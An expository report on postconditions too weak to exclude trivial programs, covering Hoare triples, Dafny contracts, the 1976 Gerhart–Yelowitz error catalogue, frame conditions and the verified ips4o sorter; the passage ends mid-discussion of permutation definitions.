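# Postconditions that trivial programs can satisfy

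## What a postcondition promises and how it can promise too little

A postcondition states what must be true when a program finishes. A precondition states what the program may assume about its input, and the two together make up a specification, also called a contract. Computer scientists have used such pairs to prove programs correct since the late 1960s, and tools called verifiers now do much of the proving automatically. Unlike a test, a proof covers every permitted input.

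However, if the postcondition requires too little, a trivial program that does none of the intended work can satisfy it and pass verification. The usual example is a sorting routine whose specification requires only ordered output, which a program can satisfy by always returning an empty list. A 1976 catalogue of published errors included such cases, in specifications that specialists had written and read. Researchers have since found more in verified systems and in programs where a language model wrote both the code and the contract.

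### What the verifier proves

In 1969, Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* used the notation P {Q} R to mean that if the assertion P is true before the program Q starts, the assertion R will be true when Q completes. Most writers now use {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition. The whole expression is called a Hoare triple. For example, {x ≥ 0} y := x + 1 {y > 0} holds because adding 1 to a non-negative number gives a positive number.

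Hoare's rules gave no way to prove that a program stops, so he took the postcondition R to describe the results only if the program terminates. Under that reading, an endless loop satisfies every postcondition, even one that is always false.

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, removes this particular loophole. It spells the precondition `requires` and the postcondition `ensures`, and a small method (Dafny's word for a procedure) looks like this:

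```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures y >= 0
{
  y := if x < 0 then -x else x;
}
```

According to Dafny's beginners' guide, the verifier proves that the body satisfies the contract, that no run-time error such as an out-of-range index can occur, and that the method terminates, except for loops the programmer has specially marked. The proof also depends on assumptions. Hoare had already made his conclusions conditional on a correct compiler and correct hardware, and the guide adds that the code matches the annotations "assuming they are correct, of course!" The proof doesn't check whether the annotations express what their author wanted.

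The guide then shows that `Abs` still verifies when its whole body is replaced with `y := 0`, since zero is not negative. The weak postcondition also limits what Dafny can prove about callers. When Dafny checks a method that calls `Abs`, it uses the contract of `Abs` and ignores the body, so after `v := Abs(3)` it can prove `0 <= v` but not `v == 3`, even if the body is correct. Hoare listed among the benefits of proving programs that a programmer may always replace a subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness, and under this contract that allows `y := 0` to replace a correct implementation of absolute value.

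### Admitted outputs and strength

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, a tool for checking Dafny specifications, make the looseness of a contract measurable with one definition. Treat the postcondition as a yes-or-no condition Q(x, y) on an input x and an output y. The admitted outputs for x are then

A(x) = {y : Q(x, y)}.

Verifying a program M shows that, for every x the precondition permits, M(x) is in A(x), the set of outputs the postcondition allows. It doesn't check which other outputs are in that set. For an absolute-value function with only `ensures y >= 0`, A(−3) contains every non-negative integer. Adding `ensures y == x || y == -x` reduces it to {3}.

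A postcondition is too weak if it allows an output that the author did not intend, and too strong if it rejects one that the author would accept. Silva and colleagues use a more mechanical test, calling a specification weak if A(x) has more than one member for some permitted x, and strong if A(x) has exactly one member for every permitted x. Several tools built since 2024 search for proof of either property, but the test does not take the author's intention into account, and a specification can be loose on purpose, often with good reason. For example, the University of Maryland's course notes *Getting Started with Dafny* include a method `Index(n)` that may return any i with 0 ≤ i < n. Both `i := n / 2` and `i := 0` verify, so the specification is weak by the mechanical test, but it is adequate for an author who only needs some valid index.

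A postcondition Q₁ is stronger than Q₂ if Q₁ implies Q₂, meaning that every pair (x, y) that satisfies Q₁ also satisfies Q₂. For each input, Q₁ then admits a subset of the outputs that Q₂ admits. The postcondition `true` is the weakest, since every output satisfies it. *Specifications*, a chapter of the Dafny reference manual, gives `ensures true` as the default for a method with no `ensures` clause, so such a method verifies with any body that terminates and avoids run-time errors. The postcondition `false` is the strongest, since no output satisfies it, and so no terminating program can satisfy it.

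Hoare built this ordering into his logic as the rules of consequence. If a program ensures R, and R implies S, then the program ensures S. Weakening a postcondition can therefore only add to the set of acceptable programs, so an author with a failing proof can easily make it pass by deleting the clause that fails. With preconditions, strengthening has this effect, because the contract then covers fewer inputs. If no input can meet the precondition, every program satisfies the contract.

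### Sorting the list [2, 1, 2]

*Djinnlang* (2026), the description of a language with a language model inside its compiler, calls sorting the canonical example for any specification language. It is also the easiest place to watch a postcondition go wrong. In Dafny-like notation, with |b| for the length of b:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
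{
  b := [];
}
```

This verifies because an empty list has no two positions to compare, so nothing in it can be out of order. The postcondition mentions only `b` and lacks a relational clause, one that ties the output to the input. In practice, sortedness and the relation to the input are easily separated. *VerifyThis 2019* (2020), the report on a program verification competition, lists "the output is sorted" and "the output is a permutation of the input" as separate tasks for the same algorithm. A team that stopped after the first would have proved a property that the empty-list program also has.

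The obvious fix is to require `|b| == |a|`, which excludes the empty list but still allows a program that returns |a| zeros. To see how much each further clause excludes, we can take the input [2, 1, 2] and consider only the 1,000 possible outputs of length three with values from 0 to 9.

| Clauses, besides length three | Outputs admitted | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 220 | every list that never decreases |
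| Order and equal sum | 5 | [0,0,5], [0,1,4], [0,2,3], [1,1,3], [1,2,2] |
| Order and same set of values | 2 | [1,1,2], [1,2,2] |
| Order and same multiset | 1 | [1,2,2] |

A postcondition that requires only order allows 220 outputs, because each choice of three values from ten, repeats allowed, has exactly one ordered arrangement. There are 120 ways to choose three different values, 90 ways to choose one value twice and another once, and 10 ways to choose the same value three times.

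The input adds up to 5, and only five of the 220 lists have that sum. The clause ties the output to the input, but a useless program can still satisfy the postcondition. For any non-empty list of non-negative numbers, the program can add up the input and return zeros followed by the total, here [0, 0, 5].

The set of values in the input is {1, 2}. A sorted output of length three that uses exactly these values must repeat one of them, and the set does not record which, so both [1, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 2] satisfy the postcondition. A multiset also records how often each value occurs, here one 1 and two 2s, so the only sorted list it allows is [1, 2, 2].

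Neither the sum check nor the set check is stronger than the other: [0, 0, 5] passes only the sum check, and [1, 1, 2] passes only the set check. Together they admit only [1, 2, 2] on this input, but they can admit wrong answers on others. For the input [1, 2, 2, 2, 3], the list [1, 1, 2, 3, 3] has the same length, sum and set of values. A mistake in the order clause can make a postcondition too weak and too strong for the same input. If `<` is typed in place of `<=`, 120 lists remain for the three-element input, and the correct answer is not among them.

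The repair in Dafny is one line, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`. The same pair of conditions appears in *Loop invariants* (2012), a survey of sorting and other algorithms, as `perm (a, old a)` and `sorted (a)`, where `old a` means the array before the program ran. *Equivalence Checking of Non-deterministic Operations* (2019) gives a short proof by induction that, for every input and not just [2, 1, 2], exactly one output satisfies both conditions. Two sorted permutations of one list must both begin with its smallest element, and the same argument then applies to the rest of each list.

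The proof needs a total order, meaning that any two elements can be compared and that two elements which tie are equal. Integers have such an order, but records often do not. In UT Austin's *Specifications for a Sorting Program*, a teaching text, the program sorts entries by a key, such as the name in a phone book, and entries with equal keys may come in either order. The specification has both the order clause and the permutation clause, but it still allows several outputs when different entries share a key. It is too weak only if the author cared about the order of ties.

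### Gaps that recur

A sorting postcondition without a permutation clause has the most common gap, which is the lack of any clause relating the output to the input. A typical example is `ensures result >= 0`. Silva and colleagues found it on a benchmark method that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. The benchmark labelled this specification strong, but the method still verified when its body was replaced by `result := 0`. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a maximum step of 1, the original method returns 462. A predicate's name can hide the same gap. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) give a method whose postcondition uses a predicate called `MaxCorrect`, which accepts any non-negative number. The method returns 0 for [5, 3, 7].

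A postcondition can also include a relational clause that is too weak. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a `Max` method whose result must be at least as large as every element of the array. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], this allows 100 unless the postcondition also requires the result to be an element of the array. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the same fault, a contract for finding a shortest list in a collection. The contract fixes the length of the answer but doesn't require the answer to be in the collection, so [9] passes as a shortest member of {[1, 2], [3]}.

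A postcondition can also promise too little when its author writes an implication but means an equivalence. Take a search with `ensures found ==> key in s`. The program `found := false` satisfies it for every list, because an implication is true whenever its left side is false. With `<==>` in place of `==>`, the program must also set `found` to true whenever the key is in the list. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu et al., 2026) gives a less obvious example. The task is to return the largest index at which an element is smaller than its predecessor, or −1 if there is none. One formalization accepts −1 even when such an index exists, as in [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], where the right answer is 1.

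When a method returns several results, its postcondition can also fail to mention one of them. Suppose the search returns both `found` and `pos`, and its only postcondition is `ensures found <==> key in s`. This clause specifies `found` exactly but doesn't constrain `pos`, so a program can search correctly and still return position 0 every time.

A program can sometimes satisfy a postcondition by changing its inputs. Hoare's 1969 example was division of x by y using repeated subtraction, with quotient q and remainder r. The postcondition required r < y and x = r + y × q. The assignments x := 0, y := 1, q := 0, r := 0 satisfy both conditions from any starting values, since 0 < 1 and 0 = 0 + 1 × 0. Hoare called his condition "necessary (but not sufficient)" for correctness. One remedy is to refer to the initial values of x and y in the postcondition. Another is a frame condition, which states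 which parts of the state a program may change. Dafny makes input parameters read-only and lets a method change existing arrays or objects only if a `modifies` clause covers them. The method may still overwrite anything that the clause covers and the postcondition does not constrain.

The last gap is the vacuous clause, which holds regardless of what the program does. The postcondition of a method that sorts an array in place should include `multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))`. Without `old`, the clause compares the final array with itself, so it is true of any array. An impossible precondition also makes the whole contract vacuous. Dafny's reference manual gives the example of a method whose parameter type has no values. The method's postcondition is `seven == 7` and its body assigns 10 to `seven`, but it verifies because nobody can call it.

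### Opposite uses of "sound" and "complete"

Researchers often describe these faults with the words "sound" and "complete", but they define the words differently. *SpecRL*, by Huang and colleagues, calls a specification sound if it allows everything the program can do, and complete if it allows nothing else. Wang and colleagues call a specification sound if everything it allows is correct, and complete if it allows everything correct. Dai and colleagues use the same definitions. `ensures true` is therefore sound but incomplete in *SpecRL*, and complete but unsound in the other two papers.

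The papers also use different standards. Huang and colleagues compare the specification with the program as written, Wang and colleagues with a reference contract, and Dai and colleagues with what the user meant. A specification that faithfully describes a buggy program could score perfectly on the first comparison and fail the other two. To avoid the clash, the rest of this report replaces both words with "too weak" and "too strong", as defined above, and uses the author's intention as the standard.

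## 1969–1976: published specifications that trivial programs satisfied

In 1969, the year of Hoare's paper, specialists were already publishing specifications that trivial programs could satisfy. Seven years later, Gerhart and Yelowitz's *Observations of Fallibility in Applications of Modern Programming Methodologies* (1976) collected errors from published algorithms, many of which were used to teach formal specification and correctness proofs. Gerhart's NASA report, *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors* (1976), included the article as an appendix before it appeared in a journal and added her remarks on how the errors had escaped notice.

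The catalogue covers 12 programs or classes of programs from 18 papers and theses. Four entries concern specifications, and for three of these Gerhart and Yelowitz wrote trivial programs that satisfied the specification as published. All three original programs did what was intended, so running them would not have exposed the gaps. Gerhart and Yelowitz came across the errors in their normal reading, without looking for them, so the catalogue can't be used to estimate how common such gaps were. They did appear in the theses behind two early program verifiers.

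### A test for primes

One of the programs sets a flag J to 0 if a number A is prime and to 1 if it isn't. King used it in his 1969 thesis to show the power of a mechanical verifier, and Wegbreit used it to illustrate a tool that generates assertions about loops. It also appears in Peter Deutsch's thesis, *An interactive program verifier* (1973). Deutsch wrote that his verifier owed "an enormous amount" to King's. He described verification as proving that a program conforms to a given statement of intent, but the statement used for the prime test left out part of the intent.

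```
I := 2;
while A mod I ≠ 0 do I := I + 1;
if I = A then J := 0 else J := 1
```

The program tries 2, 3, 4 and so on until it reaches a number I that divides A. If A is prime, the search runs all the way up to A itself. The precondition requires A to be at least 2, and the postcondition consists of two implications:

```
J = 0  ==>  no k with 2 <= k < A divides A
J = 1  ==>  I divides A
```

A reader who has the program in mind will find the second line natural, because I is the divisor that the loop has just found. However, the postcondition doesn't require I to lie between 1 and A, and it doesn't mention a search. Gerhart and Yelowitz gave five short programs that satisfy it, and proposed this repair, in which A₀ is the value of A on entry:

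```
J = 0  ==>  no k with 2 <= k < A divides A
J = 1  ==>  some k with 2 <= k < A divides A
J = 0 or J = 1
A = A₀
```

| Trivial program | Why it meets the published postcondition | Repaired clause that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| `J := 2` | J is neither 0 nor 1, so both implications are vacuous | J = 0 or J = 1 |
| `I := 1; J := 1` | 1 divides every number | some k with 2 ≤ k < A divides A |
| `I := A; J := 1` | A divides itself | some k with 2 ≤ k < A divides A |
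| `J := 1; A := 0; I := 1` | 1 divides 0 | A = A₀ |
| `J := 0; A := 1` | no k satisfies 2 ≤ k < 1 | A = A₀ |

The second and third programs report every number as composite, so they are wrong only when A is prime. The last two give A a new value and set J to match it. Without the clause A = A₀, both `J := 0; A := 1` and `J := 1; A := 4` would still satisfy the other three lines of the repair.

Gerhart and Yelowitz also noted that King's verifier could have given its user a clue, because the original program meets the published postcondition even without the precondition. When the loop stops, I divides A and no smaller number from 2 upwards does. If I equals A, the first implication holds; otherwise J is 1 and the second holds. This argument doesn't assume that A is at least 2. If A is 0, the program stops at once with I = 2 and J = 1, which satisfies the published postcondition because 2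 divides 0. The repaired version above rules out this result, since no k satisfies 2 ≤ k < 0, so a proof of it must use the precondition. An unused assumption only suggests that the postcondition is too weak. Gerhart and Yelowitz thought that a person doing the proof by hand would probably notice the unused assumption, whereas a machine proof could succeed without anyone inspecting it.

They traced the gap to not defining "prime" separately. If the author first defines prime(A), the specification can require that either J = 0 and prime(A), or J = 1 and not prime(A), and that A keeps its initial value. This reads almost like the informal request, so an omission is easier to see. Somebody still has to check the definition, however, as the `MaxCorrect` predicate in the previous section illustrates.

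### Sorting by writing zeros

The next entry covers sorting and searching, and cites King, Deutsch, a 1975 conference paper by Harlan Mills and a 1975 textbook by McGowan and Kelly. Gerhart and Yelowitz wrote that authors often required only that the array A end up in order, and omitted the clause making it a permutation of the initial array A₀. The following loop then "sorts" any array of N numbers:

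```
for I := 1 to N do A[I] := 0
```

They credited this observation to two works from 1971. Ralph London's "Software reliability through proving programs correct" was a paper for an IEEE conference on fault-tolerant computing, and Hoare's *Proof of a Program* gives a correctness proof for his algorithm Find. Given an array and a position f, Find rearranges the array so that position f holds the value it would hold after a full sort, with nothing larger before it and nothing smaller after it. An array of zeros also has this property, so a postcondition that requires only this has the same gap as the sorting specification. Gerhart and Yelowitz wrote in their acknowledgements that parts of the sorting case, along with two other cases that earlier articles had discussed, "first sowed the seeds of doubt" in their minds.

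Three of the four works in the entry came out in 1973 or 1975, after London and Hoare had made the point in print. But the entry does not identify which work left out which clause, and some of the examples concern searching, so it does not show that three authors ignored a published warning about sorting.

The catalogue also includes London's paper for a mistake. He had taken a program by Peter Naur that breaks a text into lines, corrected an error in it and proved several properties of the result. One was that the words the program outputs are correct. He did not prove that the program outputs all the words, and it could in fact stop with the last word still in its buffer. A program that printed nothing would also satisfy this property, because it would never print a word incorrectly. Gerhart and Yelowitz attributed the mistake to the loose specification of the task, and noted that this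 was one of the earliest published attempts to prove a realistic program. London had spotted the gap in sorting, yet he relied on a property with a similar gap in the same paper.

Authors tend to omit the permutation clause because it is, in Gerhart and Yelowitz's words, "messy to state and prove", especially with the inductive assertion method, in which the prover attaches a claim to each loop and shows that every pass preserves it. Many authors argued instead that if a program changes an array only by swapping pairs of elements, the result must be a permutation of the input. Gerhart and Yelowitz accepted this as long as the author says explicitly that order is only part of the specification. This condition matters because the argument depends on the text of one particular program. Under Hoare's rule for replacing subroutines, a programmer who relies on the written postcondition can replace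 the swapping program with the loop that writes zeros.

### Three true facts that do not define a permutation

Proofs about sorting often use three facts about permutations:

1. Every array is a permutation of itself.
2. Swapping two elements of an array gives a permutation of it.
3. If A is a permutation of B, and B is a permutation of C, then A is a permutation of C.

Gerhart and Yelowitz warned against treating these three facts as a definition of a permutation, because the relation "A and B have equal sums" also satisfies them. An array has the same sum as itself, a swap leaves the sum unchanged, and if A and B have equal sums and so do B and C, then so do A and C. But [0, 0, 5] and [2, 1, 2] have equal sums and are not permutations of each other. A relation that holds between any two arrays also satisfies the three facts.

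They added that a proof can still fairly use the three facts. All three are true of real permutations, so anything that follows from them is too. Nobody can use them to prove that the zero-writing loop permutes its input.

The facts are not enough when someone needs to draw a conclusion from the postcondition. Suppose a sorting routine has the postcondition `Permutation(A, A₀)`, and a verifier has only these three facts about `Permutation`. The verifier can't prove that the largest number in A₀ is still in A after a call to the routine, because the facts would also hold if `Permutation` meant only that the sums are equal. Similarly, an author who checks a definition only against the three facts may end up with one that accepts [0, 0, 5].

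Counting how often each element occurs closes the gap. In a working note, McCarthy (1978) proposed axioms for bags (the multisets of the previous section) based on a function that does this counting. Two bags are equal if the counts agree for every element. As McCarthy understood it, a verification group at Stanford instead used axioms for a predicate that is true when one array is a permutation of another. That approach seemed to him more peculiar to sorting, whereas bags are useful elsewhere.

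### Searching by planting the key

A search program looks for a value KEY in positions 1 to N of a table TAB and reports the position I. The usual output specification, as Gerhart and Yelowitz gave it, was that either KEY = TAB(I) with I between 1 and N, or KEY is not in the table. Two programs satisfy it without searching:

```
I := 1; TAB(I) := KEY
N := 0; I := 0
```

The first writes the key into the table and then finds it there. The second shrinks the table to nothing, so the key can't be in it. The missing clause requires TAB, N and KEY to have the same values at the end as at the start. Programmers follow this rule without being told, because people commonly understand that a search does not destroy what it searches. Gerhart and Yelowitz nevertheless found it hard to argue that the two programs were formally incorrect.

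The clause needs careful wording because a correct search may change part of the table. Gerhart's report describes a version that first stores KEY in position N + 1, just past the end of the data. The loop is then certain to find the key, so it needs only one comparison per step instead of two. Forbidding changes to the whole array would reject this program, but forbidding changes only to positions 1 to N allows it and still excludes both trivial programs. Gerhart and Yelowitz also noted that an algorithm meant to insert a missing key is a different case.

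Even the repaired specification allows I to have any value when the key is absent. The caller has to look at TAB(I) to find out whether the key is present, but I might not be a valid position in the table.

### A magic square of zeros

The third case came from Gerhart's own 1972 thesis on verifying APL programs, in which she proved the correctness of a program that generates magic squares. For an odd number N, the specification required an N × N matrix whose rows, columns and main diagonals all have the same sum. A matrix of zeros meets this requirement.

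A magic square must also contain each number from 1 to N² exactly once. Gerhart and Yelowitz stated this missing clause in two parts: every element of the matrix is one of these numbers, and every one of these numbers appears in the matrix. The first part alone would allow a matrix filled with ones. The second part is enough by itself, because N² different numbers fit into N² cells only if each appears once. Requiring the correct sum instead would not be enough, since every line of a 3 × 3 square filled with fives adds up to 15, as in a magic square. The specification should also keep N unchanged. Otherwise, a program could set N to 1 and return the one-cell square that contains 1.

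Gerhart had made this error herself. She and Yelowitz wrote that "the omitted requirement was simply forgotten". The proof for a real magic square generator is difficult and uses several results from number theory, and she became so absorbed in it that she never finished the output specification. Once the example had served its purpose in the thesis, she considered it complete.

Gerhart and Yelowitz learned of the gap from a second-hand story about a computer science professor who had set the magic square as a programming assignment, with the same incomplete requirements. One student handed in a program that set every element to 0. The professor was furious, but had to accept that the program was consistent with the specification. Gerhart and Yelowitz named neither person. The student had reason to look for the least work the specification allowed, while Gerhart had been looking for a proof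 about a program she already had.

### Four explanations

Gerhart and Yelowitz offered four explanations for the specification errors. One was that some authors had never meant their specifications to be complete. These authors split a proof into parts because different techniques suited different parts, and published only one part. "Correct" is then a technical term meaning that a program agrees with whatever its specification states.

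Other gaps come from unspoken conventions. The word "searching" implies that the table and the key stay unchanged, and "testing whether A is prime" implies the same of A. Gerhart and Yelowitz thought it debatable whether a specification must state this. They argued that in a formal setting it is fair to assume a program may change anything its specification doesn't mark as unalterable. They suggested an explicit convention for this, and frame conditions serve that purpose in later languages.

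They rejected both excuses for the prime test and the magic square, and said the errors were slips made in translating the concepts into formal text. The authors either had not checked that the specification captured the concept, had not seen the need to check, or had no tools for checking.

Some problems are very hard to specify. Naur's line-breaking program has an English specification of three short rules, which leave open whether two blanks in a row end one word or two, and how the text should end. Gerhart and John Goodenough had tried to improve the wording and concluded that no English version could avoid both ambiguity and excessive length. The catalogue's fourth specification entry, on linked data structures, is another example. Gerhart and Yelowitz wrote to Donald Knuth about an algorithm in one of his books, and he replied that certain pointers never point to the head of a list,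 although the algorithm tests for that case. They needed several more readings to settle on an interpretation. They listed the entry as a point of contention and acknowledged that they might have misread the books.

An author knows about the missing clause when publishing a partial proof or relying on a convention, but not when making a slip. The published specification looks the same in each case, so a reader can't tell which happened. This is why the first remedy on their list is to state what the specification omits, why, and how to deal with the omission.

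### The absurd program test

The "absurd program test" is the remedy that most directly targets trivial programs. The tester tries to "find the shortest program which satisfies the specifications" instead of starting with a preconceived solution. If that program obviously fails to do what the informal request meant, the specification is inadequate.

The prime test shows why the search for trivial programs must be repeated after each repair. The shortest program that satisfies the published specification is `J := 2`. Adding the clause "J = 0 or J = 1" excludes it, but `I := 1; J := 1` still passes. Requiring a real divisor between 1 and A excludes that program, but `J := 0; A := 1` still passes. Once the specification also forbids changing A, every remaining program must give the right answer for the A it received.

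The test can also miss gaps. An absurd program that meets the specification proves it too weak, but failing to find one proves little, because the tester may simply not have thought of it. If a sorting specification requires ordered output with the same sum as the input, a loop that writes zeros fails on [2, 1, 2]. A tester might stop there without thinking of a program that writes zeros followed by the total, which gives [0, 0, 5].

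Gerhart and Yelowitz suggested two more checks that an author can do alone. The first is to break the specification into cases and compare each with the informal concept. The second is to rewrite the specification, in a different way or at a later date, and prove that the two versions agree.

They also recommended an independent verifier who is naive about the problem, critical, and familiar with these techniques. The naivety makes sense given their second explanation, since someone who already knows what "sorting" means is likely to mentally fill in the permutation clause without noticing that it is missing. But the verifier must also be skilled at probing specifications, which is a demanding combination. They drew all of this advice from their cases and did not report testing it.

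Gerhart thought ordinary testing was less likely than proof to expose specification errors, because a tester would simply compare the program's output with the specification, and these programs satisfied theirs. The assertions in a proof restate the specification in pieces, so a mismatch between the two may show up. A proof can still miss such errors, as King's verifier and her own thesis show.

### Who should have noticed

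Gerhart and Yelowitz did not think that the errors reflected badly on the people who made them. "If blame is to be laid anywhere, it should go to the reviewers", they wrote, and they included other readers who had missed the errors. This criticism only partly applies to the specification cases, because King's, Deutsch's and Gerhart's examples came from doctoral theses, which don't go through journal review. Gerhart and Yelowitz did argue that at least one competent person other than the writer must have read each unreviewed work.

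In her report, Gerhart added that few of the errors in the catalogue had been known before the study, and that neither authors nor readers had published corrections. She granted that pressure to publish makes authors and reviewers hasty, but she mainly attributed the missed errors to "some kind of mystique" surrounding these articles. This is a conjecture, and the specification errors have a simpler possible explanation. The programs were right, so a reader who tried one would have found nothing to correct.

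The study's reception suggests another reason corrections were rare. One prominent computer scientist called it "morbid, dissecting cadavers rather than devising new and better treatments". Gerhart noticed that colleagues went quiet around her for fear of being the next example, although she did not want to embarrass them.

### The sorting example in the classroom

Of these cases, sorting became a standard lesson. A University of Washington course slide presents it as "another classic mis-specification". The slide gives a postcondition that requires only sorted order, then a loop that satisfies it by setting `a[i] := i`, which fills the array with 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is slightly harder to catch than filling it with zeros, because it would pass even if the postcondition required strictly increasing values. The slide fixes the postcondition by also requiring the final array to be a permutation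 of the original, with a warning that a specification for stable sorting, which keeps equal keys in their original order, is more complicated still.

An exercise from RISC, a research institute for symbolic computation in Austria, applies the same lesson to partitioning, in which a program moves all elements less than a value v to the front of an array segment. Students write the specification themselves, and the instructions require it to state that the array holds the same elements as before, possibly in a different order. Without that clause, a program could fill the segment with copies of v and report that the front part is empty. A hint explains that two arrays of the same length hold the same values if and only if some permutation of the indexes turns one into the other.

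Other teachers put the requirement in the rules of the problem. In the University of Scranton's *Solution of 2-Color version of the Dutch National Flag Problem*, the program must arrange red and blue elements so that no blue one comes before a red one. It may change the array only by swapping pairs of elements, so it cannot paint every element red. This is the shortcut that Gerhart and Yelowitz accepted, with the restriction stated openly, and it works as long as the restriction is always given with the postcondition. In both the RISC exercise and the Scranton problem, the teacher has already noticed what the specification would otherwise leave out, so students skip the step at which the published authors failed.

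## After 1976: tying outputs to inputs and protecting the rest of the state

Gerhart and Yelowitz wanted specification writers to state what a program may change and how its output relates to its input. Specification languages have since added notation for both. Some also apply a default when the writer omits a clause, so that the omission does less damage. But a default has to suit every program, so it can't supply the clause that relates a sorted array to the original, which is specific to sorting.

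### Naming the initial value

Suppose a procedure should add 1 to a variable i. The postcondition i = i + 1 is false for every number, because both sides refer to the final value. In Hoare's notation, an author has to name the initial value, for example by adding i = i₀ to the precondition and requiring i = i₀ + 1 in the postcondition. Someone who skips this step might write a postcondition about only the final value, such as i > 0, which `i := 1` satisfies.

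Larch/C++, a specification language for C++, marks both the initial and the final value. Leavens and Baker specify this procedure with i^ for the value before the call and i' for the value after it. The postcondition is i' = i^ + 1, and the precondition requires i^ to be below the largest value of its type so that the addition can't overflow. Dafny and JML (the Java Modeling Language, for specifying Java programs) mark only the initial value, with `old(...)` and `\old(...)`. This notation is shorter, but if an author forgets the mark, the clause is still legal, like the multiset clause that compares an array with itself.

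An author can also apply `\old` to the wrong expression. A Java array variable holds a reference to the array, and sorting in place changes the contents but not the reference. `\old(v[0])` is therefore the first element before the sort, while `\old(v)[0]` is the first element after it. Dafny's `old` works the same way. A reviewer who checks only that `old` appears in the permutation clause could accept a vacuous clause.

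### Division with remainder

To divide x by y is to find a quotient q and a remainder r with x = q·y + r. If the postcondition requires only this equation, the program `q := 0; r := x` satisfies it for every x and y. Divided by 5, 17 then gives quotient 0 and remainder 17. The equation does tie the outputs to the inputs, but any integer q satisfies it with r = 17 − 5q. The remainder needs a bound on both sides:

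| Clauses, besides 17 = 5q + r | Pairs (q, r) admitted |
|---|---|
| None | one for every integer q, such as (0, 17) |
| r ≥ 0 | (3, 2), (2, 7), (1, 12), (0, 17), (−1, 22) and so on |
| r < 5 | (3, 2), (4, −3), (5, −8), (6, −13) and so on |
| 0 ≤ r < 5 | (3, 2) |

Hoare's 1969 postcondition had the upper bound r < y but no lower bound. He didn't need a lower bound because his variables ranged over non-negative integers. In a language with negative integers, the program `q := x; r := x - x*y` satisfies his two clauses whenever x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1. For 17 and 5, it returns quotient 17 and remainder −68.

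Filliâtre's *Euclidean division* adapts Hoare's program, which divides a by b, for the verifier Why3. Its postcondition bounds the remainder r on both sides, 0 ≤ r < b, and its precondition requires b to be positive. Hoare had no precondition, and his theorem covers division by zero only because the program then loops forever.

Filliâtre's program starts with q = 0 and r = a, then repeatedly adds 1 to q and subtracts b from r until r is less than b. The equation q·b + r = a is true before the loop starts and after every pass, which makes it a loop invariant. So the trivial program is the real program with its loop deleted. The proof of a loop combines the invariant with the reason the loop stopped, here r < b. A postcondition that contains only the invariant omits r < b, which the loop is needed to establish. Similarly, if a program sorts by swapping elements, the array is a permutation of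 the input throughout, so a postcondition that requires only a permutation admits a program that does nothing.

The function returns only the quotient, so its postcondition states that some r exists with the right properties. The bounds on r matter even more here, because without them any result would satisfy the clause with r = a − result·b.

### The frame problem

Hoare's postcondition also allowed a program to change x and y. Two extra clauses would fix that, but most programs have far more state than two numbers. Suppose a bank's program stores a balance, an owner and a credit limit for each account. The postcondition of `Deposit` requires the new balance to be the old one plus the amount paid in. A program that also empties every other account would still satisfy this postcondition. The author could add a separate clause for each value that must stay the same, but the contract would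 grow with the program, and a new field in the account record would require a new clause in every contract.

In *On the frame problem in procedure specifications*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995) took both the name of this difficulty and a remedy for it from artificial intelligence, where researchers had to describe what an action leaves unchanged. For each part of the state, the specification's writer states which procedures could have changed it, instead of listing everything that each procedure leaves unchanged. For the credit limit, one sentence might say that if the limit has changed, someone called `SetLimit`. Writing such sentences can also remind the writer of an effect missing from a contract.

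Carroll Morgan's *The Specification Statement* (1988) had already treated a specification as a statement of the programming language, which the programmer replaces step by step with code. This is the basis of the refinement calculus, a method for deriving programs from their specifications. The usual notation is w : [pre, post], where w, the frame, lists the variables that may change. Division becomes

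q, r : [x ≥ 0 ∧ y > 0, x = q·y + r ∧ 0 ≤ r < y]

Since x and y are not in the frame, a program can't satisfy the postcondition by changing them. Likewise, a search whose frame contains only the position it returns can't write the key into the table the way one of Gerhart and Yelowitz's programs did.

A built-in frame makes specifications harder to combine. *A logic for schema-based program development* discusses an attempt to join the refinement calculus to Z, a notation for building specifications from partial descriptions called schemas. One schema might describe a change to a balance and another a change to a log of transactions. If each also required everything else to stay the same, the two would contradict each other. The laws for combining schemas in the joint system therefore have "stringent and unwelcome" side conditions.

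JML's `assignable` clause is the counterpart to Dafny's `modifies` clause. *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter* (Beckert, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) describes `assignable` as the set of memory locations a method may write to. The restriction covers only locations that existed before the call, so a method can still write to objects it creates.

The frame protects locations, not names, so if a method may change array a and the caller passes the same array as b, then b may change too. The methods in Beckert and colleagues' program take up to 11 arrays, which must all be different. JML's `\disjoint` operator states this in one clause, from which the verifier generates an inequality for each pair of arrays, giving 55 inequalities for 11 arrays.

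### Proving that a fast sorter permutes its input

That program is a Java implementation of ips4o, one of the fastest general-purpose sorting algorithms. On large random inputs, it ran 1.33 to 1.83 times as fast as the sorting routine in Java's standard library. Beckert and colleagues verified it with KeY, a prover for Java programs with JML contracts. These are the main clauses of the contract for the top-level method:

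```
requires v.length <= MAX_LEN;
ensures seqPerm(array2seq(v), \old(array2seq(v)));
ensures (\forall int i; 0 <= i < v.length-1; v[i] <= v[i+1]);
assignable v[*];
```

The function `array2seq` turns an array's contents into a mathematical sequence, and `seqPerm` holds if one sequence is a permutation of another. `\old` encloses the whole conversion, so the clause compares the final contents with the initial ones. The contract needs no clause about length because a Java array's length can't change. `MAX_LEN` is 2³¹ − 256, which excludes only the 255 largest lengths that Java's `int` type allows.

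Beckert and colleagues used two definitions of a permutation. In `seqPerm`, two sequences are permutations of each other if a one-to-one mapping π between their positions satisfies s₁[π(i)] = s₂[i] for every i. This definition is convenient for proving consequences of a known permutation, such as that both sequences have the same sum.

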